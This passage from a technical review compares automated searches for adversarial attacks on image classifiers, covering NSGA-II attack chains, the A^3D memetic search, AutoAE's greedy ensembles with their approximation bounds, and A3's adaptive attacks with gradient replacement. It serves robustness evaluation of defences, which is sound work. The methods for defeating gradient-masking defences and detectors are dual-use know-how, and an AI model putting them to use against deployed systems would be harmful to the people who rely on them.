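| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

NSGA-II found a stronger chain than reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation in less time. Its lead over random search is harder to interpret because it tried about four times as many candidates and ran for nine times as long. Mao and colleagues used an initial population of 20, then 40 generations with ten new policies each, or about $20+40\times10=420$ policies. Random search tried 100 policies in eight hours, and at that pace it could have tried 900 in the three days that NSGA-II ran.

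It is possible to estimate what those 900 would have achieved. Suppose random search picks operations, budgets and steps uniformly. The probability that a policy begins with MultiTargeted at full budget and at least 100 steps is then

$$\frac17\times\frac18\times\frac58\approx 1.1\%.$$

Such a policy breaks at least as many images as its first attack alone, because Mao and colleagues count every intermediate output. MultiTargeted alone, with 100 steps, left 50.12% robust accuracy. A sample of 100 random policies has about a 67% chance of including at least one policy of this kind, and a sample of 900 almost certainly includes one. With the same computing time, random search would very probably have come within a percentage point of NSGA-II and close to Bayesian optimisation. The published 52.09% for random search looks like the result of an unlucky sample or a different sampling rule.

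The comparison also gives only one result per method, although all four involve chance. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey of evolutionary attacks and defences, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) say the usual remedy is to give every method the same budget, repeat the runs independently, and report medians and their spread. They also note that studies of evolutionary attacks often vary several factors at once, which makes it hard to isolate the evolutionary algorithm's contribution.

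### A second comparison with a different winner

In *A^3D*, a software platform for finding attacks and robust network architectures, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) compared five methods of searching for chains of up to three attacks. Two were random search and NSGA-II. The others were local search, which makes small changes to a single policy; particle swarm optimisation, which moves each candidate towards the best settings found so far; and differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. The search also chose each attack's loss function. Each attack had at most 50 steps, and the populations had 20 members and ran for five iterations.

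The table gives robust accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images for the adversarially trained model on which they ran the searches.

| Search method | Accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ | Search time, GPU-days | Accuracy, $\ell_2$ | Search time, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | 53.4% | 0.30 | 58.4% | 0.60 |
| Particle swarm | 52.2% | 0.24 | 57.6% | 0.62 |
| Differential evolution | 50.8% | 0.15 | 58.2% | 0.78 |
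| Random search | 53.0% | 0.06 | 58.2% | 0.15 |
| NSGA-II | 52.0% | 0.97 | 57.8% | 0.58 |

Differential evolution performed best under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and particle swarm performed best under the $\ell_2$ limit. The paper's text instead names NSGA-II as the best for $\ell_\infty$ and differential evolution as the best for $\ell_2$, which contradicts its own numbers. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, NSGA-II improved on random search by one point (five images) and took 16 times as long. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, all five results are within 0.8 points (four images) of each other.

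The chains themselves plausibly explain the larger gap under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Differential evolution put MultiTargeted in its first two positions. NSGA-II's chain has no MultiTargeted attack, only PGD, the margin-loss attack and FGSM, with 38 steps in total. On a model trained with interpolated adversarial images, differential evolution's chain reduced accuracy to 36.6%, compared with 65.8% for NSGA-II's. So the result depended heavily on whether a search found the strongest attack in the pool, which is partly a matter of luck with about a hundred candidates.

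The methods also had different goals. Differential evolution, particle swarm and local search minimised only accuracy, while NSGA-II minimised both accuracy and running time. Its chain took 146 seconds on the 500 images, compared with 459 for differential evolution's. Spreading a small number of trials over fast and slow chains does not help an evaluator who only wants the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy.

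### Adding local search and a choice of starting points

Sun and colleagues proposed a memetic algorithm that combines NSGA-II with local search and uses two objectives, robust accuracy and running time. Each attack in a policy has five entries: operation, loss function, budget, steps, and starting image, which can be the original or the output of any earlier attack. Chains and ensembles are therefore two extremes of the same search space, with many mixtures between them.

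The algorithm saves time in two ways. It gives every attack in the initial population the full budget, because a policy performs poorly if none of its attacks has the full budget. It also scores early candidates on only 36 images, picked at even intervals from a list sorted by loss to include both easy and hard ones. Later, it evaluates a few finalists on the whole search set and improves the best of them by local search. Sun and colleagues tested the 36-image shortcut on 20 random policies, and the ranking agreed closely with the one from the full set (a rank correlation above 0.92, where 1 means identical order). But random policies differ a lot in strength, so the shortcut may not rank the nearly equal candidates late in a search as well, especially since a single image is worth 2.8 percentage points.

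Sun and colleagues report that their search took 3 GPU-days and their reimplementation of Mao and colleagues' search took 20. The reimplementation used chains of four attacks and a population of 40 over 20 generations, or about 840 policies. That is twice as many as in the original search, which took 3 GPU-days according to Mao and colleagues. The speedup over the original settings is therefore likely smaller than the ratio of 20 to 3.

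On 500 images and an adversarially trained model, the results were close:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain from the reimplemented search | 51.2% |
| Chain that Mao and colleagues published | 51.0% |
| AutoAttack | 50.8% |
| Policy from the memetic search | 50.6% |

The whole range is three images. Across all 20 combinations of model, dataset and norm, the reimplemented search produced a weaker chain than the published one in 14. In one of them, the model kept 44.0% accuracy under the reimplemented search's chain, compared with 36.4% under the published chain. Since both chains come from essentially the same method, the result of a single search seems to depend a good deal on chance and settings.

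The policy that gave the 50.6% result runs MultiTargeted with 100 steps and then FGSM, both from the original image, so it is an ensemble of one strong attack and one very weak one, not a chain. It took 10 minutes, compared with 91 for AutoAttack. In the eight $\ell_\infty$ searches on CIFAR-10, the winning policy was a chain three times, an ensemble twice and a mixture three times.

Sun and colleagues also isolated the effect of the starting points by running one fixed list of four attacks with all 24 possible ways of connecting them, against a model with very low robustness. An ensemble, which starts every attack from the original image, left 3.6% accuracy and took 711 seconds. A full chain of the same attacks left the same accuracy in 372 seconds. The best connections left 3.0% and the worst 5.0%, a difference of ten images. With three attacks on a CIFAR-100 model, the six possible connections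 differed by a single image, and the chain took 258 seconds against the ensemble's 303. In these two tests, chaining saved time rather than lowering accuracy. Even the small gain from the best connections is probably overstated, because they were the best of 24 on the same 500 images.

### Evolutionary attacks since 2025

Recent evolutionary attacks mostly evolve the altered image. *MoCo-EA* (2026) evolves perturbations and replaces the usual random mixing of two parents with a search along a smooth curve between them. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves the inputs of an image generator, so every candidate is a generated picture. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) tests models that divide an image into regions, using a population of 50 and up to 100 generations.

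Populations and generations of that size are practical because scoring a candidate image often takes only one run of the model. But scoring an attack chain means attacking a whole set of images. A single scoring of the chain that Mao and colleagues found takes up to 3.2 million gradient evaluations across their 4,000 search images.

The survey by Dong and colleagues compares eight representative evolutionary attacks, none of which searches over sequences of complete attacks. The closest in form is AIMED, which evolves sequences of changes to Windows program files so that the programs evade a malware detector and still work. TRG-ASO, a defence method, uses a genetic algorithm to choose the settings of PGD during adversarial training and changes them as the model becomes more robust.

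## Building an attack ensemble greedily

Unlike the attacks in a chain, those in an ensemble all start from the original image, so an evaluator can run each attack once, store which images it breaks, and work out the result of any combination by counting. AutoAE, which Liu and colleagues published in 2022, uses this property. It starts with an empty list and keeps adding the attack that breaks the most additional images per step. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it always takes the option that looks best at the moment and never revisits earlier choices.

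### The algorithm

AutoAE takes a classifier, a set of images that it classifies correctly, a pool of attacks and a limit on the total number of steps. A candidate $(a,t)$ is an attack $a$ that runs for $t$ steps. $S$ is the list of candidates chosen so far, $Q(S)$ is its success rate on the images, and $S\oplus(a,t)$ is the list with the candidate added at the end.

1. Start with an empty list.
2. For every candidate, compute the gain per step,
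$$\frac{Q(S\oplus(a,t))-Q(S)}{t},$$
and pick the candidate with the highest value. If several tie, pick the one with the fewest steps.
3. Stop if the picked candidate breaks no additional image, or if its steps would take the list over the limit.
4. Otherwise, add the candidate to the list and go back to line 2.
5. After stopping, remove every entry whose attack also appears elsewhere in the list with more steps.

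Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly and the pool has three candidate attacks. A takes 50 steps and breaks 40 images. B takes 100 steps and breaks 60, including 35 that A also breaks. C takes 50 steps and breaks 20. A also breaks five of those 20, and B breaks ten of the other 15. The table shows how many additional images each candidate would break in each round, with the gain per step in brackets.

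| Round | A, 50 steps | B, 100 steps | C, 50 steps | Picked | Broken so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 (0.80) | 60 (0.60) | 20 (0.40) | A | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 (0.25) | 15 (0.30) | C | 55 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 (0.15) | 0 | B | 70 |

In the second round, B would break more additional images than C, but it takes twice as many steps, so the algorithm adds C first. C breaks ten of the 25 images B would have added, so B adds 15 in the third round. No candidate would break anything new in a fourth round, so the algorithm stops with the list A, C, B, which takes 200 steps and breaks 70 images.

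If the evaluator stops at the first successful attack, the 40 images that A breaks take 50 steps each, the next 15 take 100 and the last 15 take 200. The average is 93 steps, compared with 96 for the order A, B, C and 111 for B, A, C.

Greedy selection can miss the best ensemble when the step limit is tighter. With 100 steps, the algorithm returns A and C, which break 55 images, although B alone would break 60. With 150 steps, it still returns A and C because adding B would bring the total to 200 steps. A and B together would fit within the limit and break 65 images.

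The stopping rule can fail much more badly. Suppose a one-step attack breaks one image, a 1,000-step attack breaks 90, and the limit is 1,000 steps. The one-step attack goes first because it has the higher gain per step. The 1,000-step attack no longer fits, so the algorithm stops with one broken image. A simple safeguard is to compare the finished list with the best single candidate that fits within the limit. Liu and colleagues also suggest letting the algorithm delete and exchange entries, which would let it swap A and C for B in the 100-step case.

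The removal in line 5 assumes that a longer run breaks every image that a shorter run of the same attack breaks. This may not be true of Auto-PGD, because its step sizes depend on the planned length of the run, so a 100-step run can follow a different path from a 50-step run. If A and B were two such runs, line 5 would delete A even though A breaks five images that B doesn't, and the total could fall from 70 to 65. The stored results can be checked for such losses without running more attacks.

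### Why the search is cheap

Liu and colleagues' pool of $\ell_\infty$ attacks contains Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, FAB, the margin-loss attack and MultiTargeted. They add DDN for $\ell_2$ attacks. Trying every number of steps up to their limit of 1,000 would give 5,000 $\ell_\infty$ candidates, so they allow each attack only eight evenly spaced step counts, which leaves 40 candidates. For example, Auto-PGD can run for 32 to 256 steps and the margin-loss attack for 125 to 1,000.

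Running all 40 candidate attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes at most 11,340 steps per image and fills a table with 200,000 yes-or-no entries. After that, the search only counts entries. The same shortcut would not work for chains, because every sequence of earlier attacks creates a new starting point. A table for chains of up to three attacks from the same 40 candidates would need 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640 runs per image.

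With a pool this small, the evaluator could skip the greedy algorithm. If shorter runs of an attack are redundant, as line 5 assumes, an ensemble uses each of the five attacks at one of eight lengths or not at all. That gives $9^5=59{,}049$ ensembles, which a computer can score from the table within minutes to find the best one for any limit. Greedy selection becomes useful for larger pools, since 20 attacks would give about $10^{19}$ ensembles.

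Liu and colleagues count steps the same way as Mao and colleagues and use the same MultiTargeted code, so their search may also underestimate how much computation that attack takes.

### Diminishing returns

Greedy selection can only go wrong to a limited extent here, because the success rate of an ensemble has two properties. It is monotone, which means that adding attacks never lowers it. It is also submodular, which means that an attack gains less, or at most the same, when it joins a longer list. For any lists $S$ and $R$ and any candidate $a$,

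$$Q(S)\le Q(S\oplus R),\qquad Q(S\oplus R\oplus a)-Q(S\oplus R)\;\le\;Q(S\oplus a)-Q(S).$$

The first inequality holds because an ensemble keeps every success of its components. The second can be proved one image at a time. Adding $a$ to a list gains an image exactly when $a$ breaks it and no attack already in the list does. Any image that $a$ gains for the longer list $S\oplus R$ is also gained for $S$, because every attack in $S$ is also in $S\oplus R$. Averaging over all images gives the inequality. In the 100-image example, B's gain shrinks from 60 to 25 and then to 15.

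In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) began with their own attack, which maximises the difference in probability between the strongest wrong class and the correct one, and added 16 others one by one. On a CIFAR-10 model with 92.23% clean accuracy, the first attack left 66.80% robust accuracy. The next three lowered this to 66.59%, and the remaining 13 only to 66.52%. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR broke 23 additional images out of 10,000 when it was added second, but only three when it was added fifteenth.

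### The two bounds

From these properties, Liu and colleagues derive a guarantee. Let $T$ be the total number of steps in the list $S$ that the algorithm returns, and $Q^*$ the highest success rate that any ensemble from the pool reaches in $T$ steps. Then

$$Q(S)\ge\left(1-\tfrac1e\right)Q^*\approx 0.63\,Q^*.$$

The proof tracks how quickly the algorithm closes the gap to $Q^*$. Suppose the list has success rate $Q_j$ before round $j$, and the best candidate takes $t_j$ steps and gains $s_j$ per step.

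Imagine adding the whole optimal ensemble to the current list. Because $Q$ is monotone, the result is at least $Q^*$. Because $Q$ is submodular, each attack in the optimal ensemble gains at most what it would gain if it were the next to join the current list, and no candidate gains more than $s_j$ per step. The optimal ensemble has at most $T$ steps, so

$$Q^*\le Q_j+T s_j.$$

The algorithm's own choice gains $t_js_j$, which is therefore at least the fraction $t_j/T$ of the remaining gap:

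$$Q^*-Q_{j+1}\le\left(1-\frac{t_j}{T}\right)(Q^*-Q_j).$$

The gap starts at $Q^*$, and the steps of all rounds add up to $T$. Multiplying the factors and using $1-u\le e^{-u}$ gives

$$Q^*-Q(S)\le Q^*\prod_j\left(1-\frac{t_j}{T}\right)\le Q^*e^{-\sum_j t_j/T}=\frac{Q^*}{e}.$$

Liu and colleagues also point out that guaranteeing a larger fraction for every problem of this type is NP-hard, so most computer scientists would not expect an efficient algorithm to do this.

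A second bound concerns the expected number of steps until an attack succeeds. If $S(t)$ is the list cut off after $t$ steps, this number is

$$C(S)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\bigl(1-Q(S(t))\bigr).$$

Without a limit on the total number of steps, the greedy list's $C$ is at most four times the lowest possible value. Liu and colleagues omit the proof and refer to a similar theorem that Streeter and Golovin published in 2007. If one image survives every attack, $C$ is infinite for every ensemble, and many images survive when the model is robust. The bound is therefore informative only if $C$ is averaged over the images that the pool can break. In the example, the average over those 70 images is the 93 steps calculated above.

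### What the bounds do not cover

The first bound compares ensembles at the number of steps the algorithm used, not at the limit the evaluator set. It still holds for the one-step attack example, where the algorithm breaks one image instead of 90, because no ensemble can break more than one image in one step.

The bound is also very loose compared with the differences that evaluators care about. Liu and colleagues' ensemble leaves 66.53% robust accuracy on the model with 92.23% clean accuracy, so its success rate is 27.9%. Even if the bound applied to this model and these test images, a better ensemble could reach a 44.1% success rate and leave 51.6% robust accuracy.

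The bound applies only to the model and images used to build the list, and only in comparison with ensembles from the same pool. Liu and colleagues' pool has no gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, to use against defences that obscure their gradients.

An attack from outside the pool can also beat the best ensemble built from it. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) changes only how Auto-PGD chooses its target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. MALT estimates how far the image has to move to reach each class, by dividing the class's gap to the top score by the size of that gap's gradient, and targets the nine nearest classes. On one CIFAR-100 model, MALT left 36.81% robust accuracy, compared with 36.86% for Liu and colleagues' ensemble and 36.88% for AutoAttack. These differences amount to only a few images,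 but MALT needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, while AutoAttack needs up to 9,727.

For chains, the proof fails in two places. In the earlier ten-image example, attack B broke image 8 only after A had altered it, so B's gain on that image was larger when A came first, which submodularity rules out. B also broke image 7 when it started from the original but not when it started from A's output, so adding the optimal attacks to an existing chain can lose images that they would have broken by themselves. The inequality $Q^*\le Q_j+Ts_j$ therefore no longer follows.

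### The test on 45 defences

Since the theory does not extend to other models, only experiments can show whether an ensemble can be reused on them. Liu and colleagues deliberately built their two ensembles on models that were no longer among the strongest, ranked 49th and 14th on their respective RobustBench leaderboards. A model that is too weak would be useless, because if every attack breaks nearly every image, the results won't separate good attacks from bad ones.

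The $\ell_\infty$ search ran for seven rounds, and line 5 then reduced the list to four entries. The $\ell_2$ search ran for five rounds and ended with three. Both ensembles include MultiTargeted and Auto-PGD with each of its two losses.

Liu and colleagues then applied the ensembles, without tuning, to 45 defences that ranked highly in January 2022 or that Mao and colleagues had tested. They used all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a fixed set of 5,000 for ImageNet. They compared their results with the leaderboard's AutoAttack figures and lowest known accuracies, and with Mao and colleagues' published results.

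| Dataset and budget | Defences | New lowest accuracies | Improvement on the previous lowest, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 20 | 15 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 15 | 4 | 0.01 to 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 5 | 5 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 5 | 5 | 0.18 to 1.44 |

The ensembles set a new lowest accuracy for 29 defences, matched the previous lowest for 14 and did not reach it for two. Most of the improvements are tiny, with a median of 0.04 points (four images out of 10,000) and 22 of the 29 below 0.1 points. On the model that then led the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard, AutoAttack had reduced accuracy to 66.58% and the new ensemble reduced it to 66.53%. Differences of this size are close to the variation between runs. When Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on three of the same models, their results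 differed from the leaderboard's by one, one and four images.

Manually built ensembles had also come close to these figures. For seven of the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ models, the lowest accuracy on RobustBench comes from the defenders' own evaluation, which added MultiTargeted to AutoAttack. AutoAE's ensemble gave a lower accuracy on three of the seven, by 0.02 to 0.04 points, the same accuracy on two, and a higher accuracy on two, by 0.02 and 0.03 points. On these models, automatic construction therefore did about as well as a simple manual addition. AutoAE's ensemble is shorter, though, and leaves out AutoAttack's 5,000 steps of Square Attack.

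Larger improvements deserve more caution. The largest was on an $\ell_2$ model from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, whose accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%. The other 14 $\ell_2$ defences all stayed within 0.04 points of their lowest known accuracy, and this model is an ordinary adversarially trained network. The ensemble may have found a real weakness, but a different copy of the model or a slightly larger perturbation budget would have the same effect. Saved adversarial images would settle the question, because anyone could check their labels and their distance from the originals.

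On ImageNet, the largest improvement was 1.44 points, from 26.24% to 24.80%, on a model from *Fast is better than free*. Part of the change in the ImageNet figures could come from software, because Liu and colleagues took the AutoAttack figures from the leaderboard instead of running AutoAttack and the new ensemble with the same installation. Croce and colleagues warn that ImageNet accuracies shift slightly between package versions, and Melamed and colleagues got AutoAttack results 0.26 to 0.40 points above the leaderboard's on five ImageNet models, which they attribute to newer libraries. Three of Liu and colleagues' five ImageNet improvements are smaller than 0.40 points, though the largest is well above that.

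### Comparison with the searched chain

Thirteen of the 45 defences also had results from Mao and colleagues' chains. Compared with the chains, the greedy ensembles left less accuracy on nine of these defences, the same on three and more on one. The largest difference was 0.09 points. Liu and colleagues report that building an ensemble took about half the GPU hours of searching for a chain.

Liu and colleagues had the harder task, because they used one ensemble per norm for all the defences, whereas Mao and colleagues searched for a separate chain for each defence. The saving is therefore more than half for anyone who evaluates many models. The comparison also suggests that Mao and colleagues gained little by searching separately for each defence.

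The two groups used different pools, so the comparison doesn't show that ensembles are better than chains in general, or that greedy search is better than a genetic algorithm. Liu and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ pool included FAB and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, which Mao and colleagues' did not. A fair test would give both methods the same pool and the same number of gradient evaluations.

### How the same defences rate now

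Xie and colleagues' 17 attacks provide a later check on three of the $\ell_\infty$ results. In each case they left slightly less accuracy than AutoAE's four:

| Clean accuracy of the model | AutoAttack, from the leaderboard | AutoAE's ensemble | 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.53% | 66.52% |
| 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.83% | 65.82% |
| 88.50% | 64.64% | 64.58% | 64.52% |

AutoAE's small improvements were plausible for these models, and adding many more gradient attacks achieved little. Adding attacks made more difference on a newer model that mixes the outputs of two networks, where Xie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 68.06% with AutoAttack and 67.07% with all 17 attacks.

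The public ratings did not yet reflect these results in spring 2026. RobustBench ranked the former CIFAR-10 leader 11th and still gave its lowest known accuracy as 66.56%. All five CIFAR-100 defences had their old ratings, and the two models with the largest improvements were still at 67.68% and 26.24% in the tables from Croce and colleagues. Liu and colleagues reported a new lowest accuracy for 29 defences, 27 of which can still be identified in these tables by their clean accuracy. For all 27, the tables list a higher accuracy under attack than AutoAE found.

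RobustBench lists some outside results. For two models on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the lowest accuracy comes from MALT. An evaluator who wants the tightest published bound on a model therefore has to search the attack literature as well as the leaderboard.

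## Searching over losses and network changes as well as attacks

Mao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues search over lists of finished attacks. Experts who break a new defence usually also change components within an attack. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, used nine different loss functions on the thirteen defences they studied. Yao, Bielik and colleagues collected such changes into a search space in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A3 (not Sun and colleagues' A^3D), searches for an attack suited to a given defended model. It needs full access to the model's code and parameters, but not to the training data.

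### What the search can change

A3 builds on eight attacks: FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB, Square Attack, DeepFool, C&W and NES. DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current image and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. C&W balances the size of the change against a margin loss. NES estimates each gradient from the model's scores at 400 or more random points near the image. Yao and colleagues kept outdated attacks in the pool because a weak attack can get past a detector that stops a strong one.

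The search also sets each attack's parameters. Auto-PGD can take 20 to 500 steps, and PGD's step size can range from a thousandth of the perturbation budget to all of it. Other parameters are the number of times to repeat a randomised attack and, if the defence itself is random, the number of model runs to average for each gradient (expectation over transformation, or EOT).

The loss can use any of five formulas: cross-entropy, the margin loss (which Yao and colleagues call hinge), DLR, the correct class's score alone, or logit matching, which compares the model's scores on the altered image with its scores on a natural one. Each can be untargeted, targeted, or the difference between the two. Cross-entropy works only with probabilities, but the other four can use raw scores or probabilities, so there are $3+4\times6=27$ variants.

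Finally, A3 can modify the network to restore useful gradients. It can remove any layer whose input and output have the same shape. It can also keep a layer but replace its gradient, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Some defences, for example, compress the image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Compression rounds numbers, and a small change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. With BPDA, the model still compresses the image, but the gradient computation treats compression as if it returned the image unchanged. A3 can also train one of two small networks to imitate the layer and use that network's gradient instead.

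A3 uses the modified network only to compute the altered image, then tests that image on the original model. The result is therefore still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, and a poor modification can only make the attack fail more often.

### A candidate attack in A3's notation

One of the 24 test models combines JPEG compression with a "reverse sigmoid", a layer that distorts the model's scores to make gradients misleading. A3 removed both layers, then selected Auto-PGD with the untargeted margin loss, followed by Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. With invented values for the parameters, these two attacks look like this:

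```
try (repeat (randomize (APGD with n_iter=100, rho=0.75
     with loss untargeted hinge with logits)), 2) for 3 ;
try (randomize (APGD with n_iter=50, rho=0.75
     with loss targeted DLR, 5 with logits)) for 3
```

The first attack runs Auto-PGD twice for 100 steps, each time from a new random point, with a limit of three seconds per image. The setting `rho=0.75` makes Auto-PGD halve its step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. If both runs fail, the second attack takes 50 steps towards each of the five most probable classes. An image on which both attacks fail requires $2\times100+5\times50=450$ gradient evaluations.

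The semicolon means that the second attack also starts from the original image, and A3 returns the first output that fools the model. This is an attack ensemble rather than a chain, although Yao and colleagues call it a sequence. They note that AutoAttack is a sequence of four attacks in the same sense.

### How the search works

A3 first settles on a modified network. It runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on every possible gradient replacement, then on every possible layer removal, and keeps the best result. This is quick, but it could miss a modification that only helps with a different loss. A3 then builds the ensemble one attack at a time, with these settings in most of the experiments:

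1. Drop all images that the ensemble already breaks, and draw 100 of the remaining ones at random.
2. Propose an attack with its parameters and loss, and score it on the 100 images. Repeat this for 64 candidates.
3. Keep the best 16, double the sample to 200 images, and score them again.
4. Keep the best four, double the sample to 400 images, and score them again.
5. Add the winner to the ensemble and start the next round. Stop after three attacks.

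Proposals come from a tree of Parzen estimators, a statistical method that compares the settings of good and bad candidates so far and favours settings that are more common among the good ones. The score of a candidate $a$ on a set of images $D$ is

$$\operatorname{score}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\bigl(\mathbf 1[a\text{ breaks }x]-\lambda\,\ell_a(x)\bigr),$$

where $\ell_a(x)$ is the cross-entropy after the attack and $\lambda$ is a weight. The second term breaks ties, which are common with only 100 images. A stronger attack normally raises the cross-entropy, so the minus sign in the published formula is probably a slip.

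Dropping weak candidates early saves most of the work. One round needs

$$64\times100+16\times200+4\times400=11{,}200$$

runs of an attack on an image, whereas scoring all 64 candidates on 10,000 images would need 640,000. The risk is that a good attack has bad luck on the first 100 images. If two attacks would break 30% and 33% of all images, for example, the weaker one will often score higher on a sample that small.

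The search is greedy, like that of Liu and colleagues' AutoAE, but it picks the attack with the highest score regardless of how many steps it takes. It also tries only a sample of the possible attacks in each round, so AutoAE's guarantee does not apply. An attack that exceeds its time limit, usually between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image, gets a score of minus infinity.

### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models under $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 or about 8/255. They gave AutoAttack gradient replacements too, to make the comparison fair, and used its version for randomised defences where appropriate. The table shows eight of the models and includes additional runs at larger search settings for two of them. For defences with a detector, an attack succeeds only if the detector accepts the altered image.

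| Defence | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, A3 | Minutes, AutoAttack | Minutes, A3's attack | Minutes, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data | 59.53% | 59.51% | 638 | 282 | 575 |
| Feature scattering | 36.74% | 37.11% | 381 | 302 | 726 |
| Input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% | 19 | 17 | 99 |
| JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 15.27% | 5.24% | 261 | 79 | 746 |
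| Adversarial training and random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 | 462 | 900 |
| k-winners-take-all | 19.82% | 11.11% | 49 | 22 | 189 |
| k-winners-take-all and adversarial training | 64.91% | 63.56% | 157 | 100 | 179 |
| The same model, 30 seconds per image | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 |
| Confidence-based detector | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 108 | 296 |
| The same model, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 205 | 659 |

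In the main result, A3 broke 3.0% to 50.8% more images than AutoAttack on ten models. With the standard settings, nine models differ by at least three points, and the largest difference is 38.1 points. The tenth model and the 50.8 figure come from the additional runs. Yao and colleagues assembled three of the ten models themselves by adding known defences to existing networks.

On five leading RobustBench models, all adversarially trained, A3 beat AutoAttack by only 0.01 to 0.08 points on four and lost by 0.02 on the fifth. Repeated runs of A3 on one of these models differed by more than that, leaving robust accuracies of 60.43%, 60.04% and 60.01%, compared with 60.04% for AutoAttack. Almost all the best attacks against these models were variants of Auto-PGD, which AutoAttack already contains. A3's large gains all came on defences that blocked gradients, added randomness or used a detector.

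Yao and colleagues report that A3's attacks were typically about twice as fast as AutoAttack on the models where accuracy was similar, but this leaves out the time spent searching for the attacks. Over the 24 models with standard settings, AutoAttack took 109 hours, while A3's attacks took 65 hours and the searches took another 192. Search and attack together took longer than AutoAttack on every model. The search could still save time for someone who reuses the attack, for instance on many versions of one defence during development.

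Extra computation also explains part of the gain on the two models with random rotation, where A3's attacks ran 1.8 and 3.3 times as long as AutoAttack. But on five of the nine models with large gains at standard settings, A3's attack was stronger and faster to run.

Attacks that experts had designed for particular defences were a harder test for A3. The creators of the confidence-based detector had reduced its accuracy to 31.6% with their own attack plus black-box attacks. A3 reduced it only to 39.54% with three attacks, but to 26.87% with eight, even though its pool lacked a key component of the expert attack. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced another detector's accuracy to 0%, while A3 reduced it to 3.07%. NES alone reduces the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model to 0.16%. Yao and colleagues removed NES from the pool to see whether the search would find a substitute.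 It found a combination of three versions of Square Attack that reduced accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 5.40% for AutoAttack.

### Which choices mattered

Tuning the parameters had a large effect. Yao and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W with the default settings of common software libraries, and recorded the strongest of the four on each of nine models. When the search could set the parameters, accuracy fell by a further 5.5 points on average, and on one model it fell from 35.0% to 17.3%. The best attack was nearly always PGD with more steps than the default and larger ones (typically 1/10 of the budget instead of 1/40). Some defences tested with hand-set PGD therefore probably looked strong only because the steps were too small.

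Restricting the search to two simple untargeted losses worsened its score by 3% on average. The searches selected the margin loss and DLR more often than cross-entropy, perhaps because many defended models are trained against cross-entropy attacks and become resistant to that loss in particular.

The network changes mattered a great deal for a few defences and not at all for most. Removing the reverse sigmoid accounted for most of the ten-point gain on the model in the notation example. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. On the model that uses it, 50 steps of Auto-PGD left 18.5% accuracy when the gradient skipped the encoding, 8.9% with a single-layer stand-in and 3.7% with a two-layer one. For JPEG compression, skipping the layer worked best.

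The search method mattered less. With 100 candidates on 100 images, the Parzen estimators beat random search by 1.3% on average and 8.0% at most. Yao and colleagues call random search competitive. This fits the earlier comparisons with NSGA-II, where a search did well if it happened to try the strongest attack in the pool. A3 also worked almost as well with a worse pool. Adding eight useless attacks and four useless losses raised the average accuracy on eight models from 9.96% to 10.30%, and trying 96 candidates per round instead of 64 brought it back to 9.97%.

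One strong attack often produced nearly all of an ensemble's successes. In several ensembles, the second or third attack is FGSM or DeepFool. Yao and colleagues explain that no candidate broke any of the remaining images in those rounds, so the choice depended on the tie-breaking term and was arbitrary.

### Limits of the method

Yao and colleagues name the incomplete search space as a main limit, so experts still have to invent new kinds of attack and add them, as Tramèr and colleagues would expect. But A3's results suggest that a search can do much of the tuning, at least for defences that resemble earlier ones.

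The other limitation is that the search does not model running time. It enforces the time limit but otherwise treats fast and slow attacks alike, so adding slow attacks to the pool can make the search impractically long. A3 also relies on the user to choose a suitable time limit. On the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model at 4/255, a limit of one second per image gave an accuracy of 63.56%, with no sign of a problem. NES fit only when Yao and colleagues allowed 30 seconds, and accuracy then fell to 17.70%. That attack ran for 38 hours on one graphics card.

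### Searching for loss formulas and attack programs

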